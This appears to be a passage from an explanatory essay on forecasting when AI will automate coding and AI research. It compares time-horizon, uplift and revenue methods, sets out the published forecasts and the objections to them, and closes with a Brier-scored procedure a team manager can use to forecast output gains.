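H, the horizon needed for full automation of coding, is hard to estimate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for it was an 80% horizon of three years, and that after Claude Opus 4.6 came out he lowered it to one year. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, a one-year horizon is 10.7 doublings away and arrives in September 2029. A three-year horizon arrives in March 2030, and a one-month horizon in the summer of 2028. Nobody has evidence that would settle which of these horizons is the right threshold, and the group itself came to doubt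 that any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the time horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the group thinks the doublings must eventually speed up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-year horizon arrives in May 2028 instead of September 2029. METR's data can't yet show whether this is happening. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

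### Uplift minus 1

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) proposed an alternative that doesn't need a horizon. It starts from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only what AI adds. When uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.2, engineers work just 9% faster than before, but AI's contribution doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

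T = d × log₂[(A − 1)/(U − 1)]

- U is coding uplift today.
- A is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists.
- d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings over 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

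| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Target of 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Target of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The target affects the forecast least. Tripling it adds only nine months, and this low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The group's full model gives a target of 32, but Kokotajlo and colleagues lowered it because AI can replace people at coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently. The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's late-2025 trial, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported 4.

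The doubling time matters most, because any error in it changes the answer in proportion, and it also has the weakest evidence. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so AI's contribution (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose five, partly in deference to colleagues who felt growth was slower. METR (2026) had already argued that an earlier Anthropic survey was little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

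Other surveys give very different doubling times. The technical workers METR surveyed reported a median value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, which implies that the gain above 1 doubles about every seven months. Their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 implies a doubling time of more than 20 months, and at that rate going from 2 to 20 would take over seven years. Value uplift isn't coding speed, and most of these people don't work at AI companies, so their answers can't simply replace Kokotajlo's five months, but they do show how much the forecast depends on the doubling time.

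Overstating uplift by a constant factor changes this forecast, though it would cancel out of a plain growth rate. If METR's respondents always overstate their uplift by a factor of 1.2, the true figures are 1.08 and 1.67, AI's contribution grew eightfold instead of 3.3-fold, and it doubles every four months. The time from March 2026 to an uplift of 20 then falls from 29 months to 19. This drop comes from dividing by a very small early contribution, which nobody has measured well, so it is a poor reason to expect full automation sooner.

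Repeated trials with the same kinds of people and tasks could supply both the starting value and the doubling time. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of its authors named uplift studies as the most notable alternative to METR's trend. Until those repeated trials exist, forecasters using this model should run it with several doubling times instead of one.

Even with a correct date for Automated Coder, the team of ten couldn't predict when its output would rise 20-fold. If coding takes half of a developer's day and becomes 20 times faster, output would rise only 1.9-fold by Amdahl's law.

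### Revenue as a third anchor

The group's third method relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters find that revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guess how much revenue the company will have when it first has an Automated Coder, and extrapolate to that level.

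A cruder calculation in the group's December 2025 model illustrates the idea. The leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. At 8-fold, revenue would grow from $20 billion to $100 trillion in about four years instead of six.

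Part of that acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. Lifland and colleagues expected growth of five- to sevenfold a year from then on, because they thought Anthropic's pace couldn't last.

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, and people rarely keep paying for something useless. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Spending doesn't track output closely either. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending grew far faster than the number of pull requests.

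Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but they are less independent than they look because one person chose the inputs for all of them. The group tried not to look at results while choosing, but says it may still have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

### The group's forecasts in August and November

In August, the three forecasters published these dates for Automated Coder. All three assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or industry slowdown.

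| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts use the same model and most of the same evidence, but their medians are more than two years apart and their 90% dates are decades apart. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

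Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

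Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The group calculates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Its most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. The group then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

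| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's own chart of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
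| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different inputs and discards every run that doesn't produce a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. In nearly all the remaining runs, automation goes unusually fast, so they give an early date. If the 1.7 is an overestimate, the filter keeps the wrong runs. When the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later again.

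It was reasonable to react to this evidence, because METR had spent weeks inside a company looking for an effect on the pace of research, whereas a launch announcement only reports that a product exists. But several rows of the table depend on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

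### The case for slower progress

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but came to doubt the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he accepts that Anthropic has sped up but argues that AI explains less of the speedup than the AI Futures Project assumes.

Faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments could explain some of the faster progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling experimental compute relative to the expected level makes research 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Two-thirds of AI progress comes from research, so overall progress becomes 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. By the same formula, doubling the pace of progress requires a researcher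 uplift of about 5.3 if experimental compute stays on trend, but only 3 if it is twice as high.

Tadepalli thinks extra compute is very likely, because a company whose researchers test ideas faster has good reason to give them more machines to test on. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that allowing for the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. But if Anthropic bought that compute because of AI's help, then AI also caused part of the compute's contribution. The distinction between AI's help and compute still matters for a forecast, because a company can run short of chips even while its agents keep improving.

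Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift hard to believe. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped them up, and the figure reached 12 in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than losing its best AI models.

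OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. GPT-5.2 was already a capable model in December 2025, so the 1.3 is a fair guide to what newer models had added since then, but it leaves out the uplift from GPT-5.2 itself. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger than 12%, but not much larger.

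The remaining objections are about how far the finding generalises. Google DeepMind seemed to fall behind its rivals until its Gemini 4 models caught up, which would be surprising if the company with the best internal AI pulled steadily ahead. METR studied progress towards automating AI research and has no evidence on whether an AI that excels at research would soon be expert at everything else, where collecting data may take much longer.

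*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a position between the two. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz also thinks people should have updated earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup six weeks before METR's report, while Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup for the year.

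Tadepalli's point about compute seems the strongest of these, because it could hold even if Anthropic's staff are right. Figures for Anthropic's experimental compute would help a lot to settle it, but outsiders don't have them. Until they do, a forecaster shouldn't treat 80% as a measured share. For the team of ten, the dispute mostly affects how much probability to put on very large changes from late 2027 onward. It matters little for the next two quarters, when the team will still be reviewing code with its current staff.

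### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours would then take one more doubling in the remaining ten months, and recent doublings had taken about four months each. In a post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

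Cotra's original range has held up better than that suggests. If GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take about a working week, as The Information reported in November, its time horizon is about 40 hours, at the top of that range. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 at METR's 131-day doubling time would have given about 60 hours by year-end. METR has changed its tasks since January, so the comparison is loose. A careful forecaster raised a median more than fourfold because of one very uncertain estimate, and the new median may prove less accurate than the old one.

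The AI Futures Project has compared actual progress with its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later, so progress could be slower than in the scenario without proving those forecasts wrong. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027.

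Progress varied widely across the measures in these averages. In the early grading, uplift was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted by that point, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to schedule. The group attributes part of the shortfall to having overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start. Then in November, METR's report put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario.

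The group's own dates have also moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the group changed how it represented the automation of research, and less because of new data. By April, Kokotajlo's median had moved forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A median date from such a model is a poor basis for planning without its range, and a change in the date may reflect a revised model rather than new evidence about AI progress.

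### Underestimating models and overestimating gains

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what models can do and overestimate how much they speed up the people using them. Cotra's January median forecast for capability was too low. In METR's first trial, economists and machine-learning experts expected AI tools to save developers a lot of time, but the tools slowed them down.

A single forecast can contain both errors. Suppose someone expects a team's coding speed and output both to rise 50% over a year. Coding speed actually rises 150%, but only a sixth of that gain reaches finished software, about the share that Demirer and colleagues found carried over from commits to releases. Output then rises 25%. The forecaster greatly underestimated the gain in coding speed but predicted twice the actual gain in output.

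Evidence that AI is advancing faster than expected and evidence of disappointing results at work don't cancel each other out. AI progress and workplace gains need separate forecasts, linked by an estimate of how much of the progress turns into gains at work. That estimate will need updating if agents take over reviewing and testing.

### A procedure for the team's forecast

The manager can now put a probability on the June question. The team's figures below are invented.

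1. Start from the trend. Commits per developer have grown 12% a quarter since the team adopted an agent. Two more quarters would bring a rise of about 25%. This trend already includes the effect of frequent new models, so the manager shouldn't add a bonus for the next one.
2. Discount for pass-through. In the same records, unreverted merges grew about half as much as commits, so the central forecast is a rise of 12.5%. The team's own ratio is better than one from public GitHub, as long as it covers several quarters.
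3. Give a range. Past forecasts of this kind missed by about 10 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, there is an 80% chance that the change will be between roughly 0% and 25%, and a 23% chance that it will reach the 20% threshold.
4. Move little on announcements. A launch with a likelihood ratio of 1.22 would raise 23% to 27% at most, and a launch the trend already assumes should barely move it. A price cut deserves more only if the team had been rationing its agents.
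5. Move more on measured outcomes, and name them in advance. Good candidates are the team's own count for January to March, a randomised comparison on its own issues, a trial in similar teams that counts completed issues, and shorter review times without more reverts or less reading. A trial result with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise 23% to 64%.
6. Score the forecast when the date comes.

For the last step, the usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is

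B = (p − o)²

- p is the forecast probability.
- o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Lower scores are better. If the manager gives a 23% chance that output will reach the threshold, the score is 0.23², or about 0.05, if it doesn't and 0.77², or about 0.59, if it does. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Cotra's 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 will score 0.01 if that doesn't happen.

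Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 25%, a forecast of 25% averages 0.19. A forecast of 50% averages 0.25, and one of 5% averages 0.23 because it incurs a large penalty when the event happens.

The score on a single question is mostly luck, so the manager should write several each quarter, such as whether merges will rise by at least 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the same for completed issues. Because these questions overlap, the average score will take a few quarters to become informative. The manager should compare it with the score of a simple rule, such as always assuming last year's growth, on the same questions. The set should leave out "A better coding model by June", since anyone could say 99%, score 0.0001 and lower the average without knowing anything about the team.
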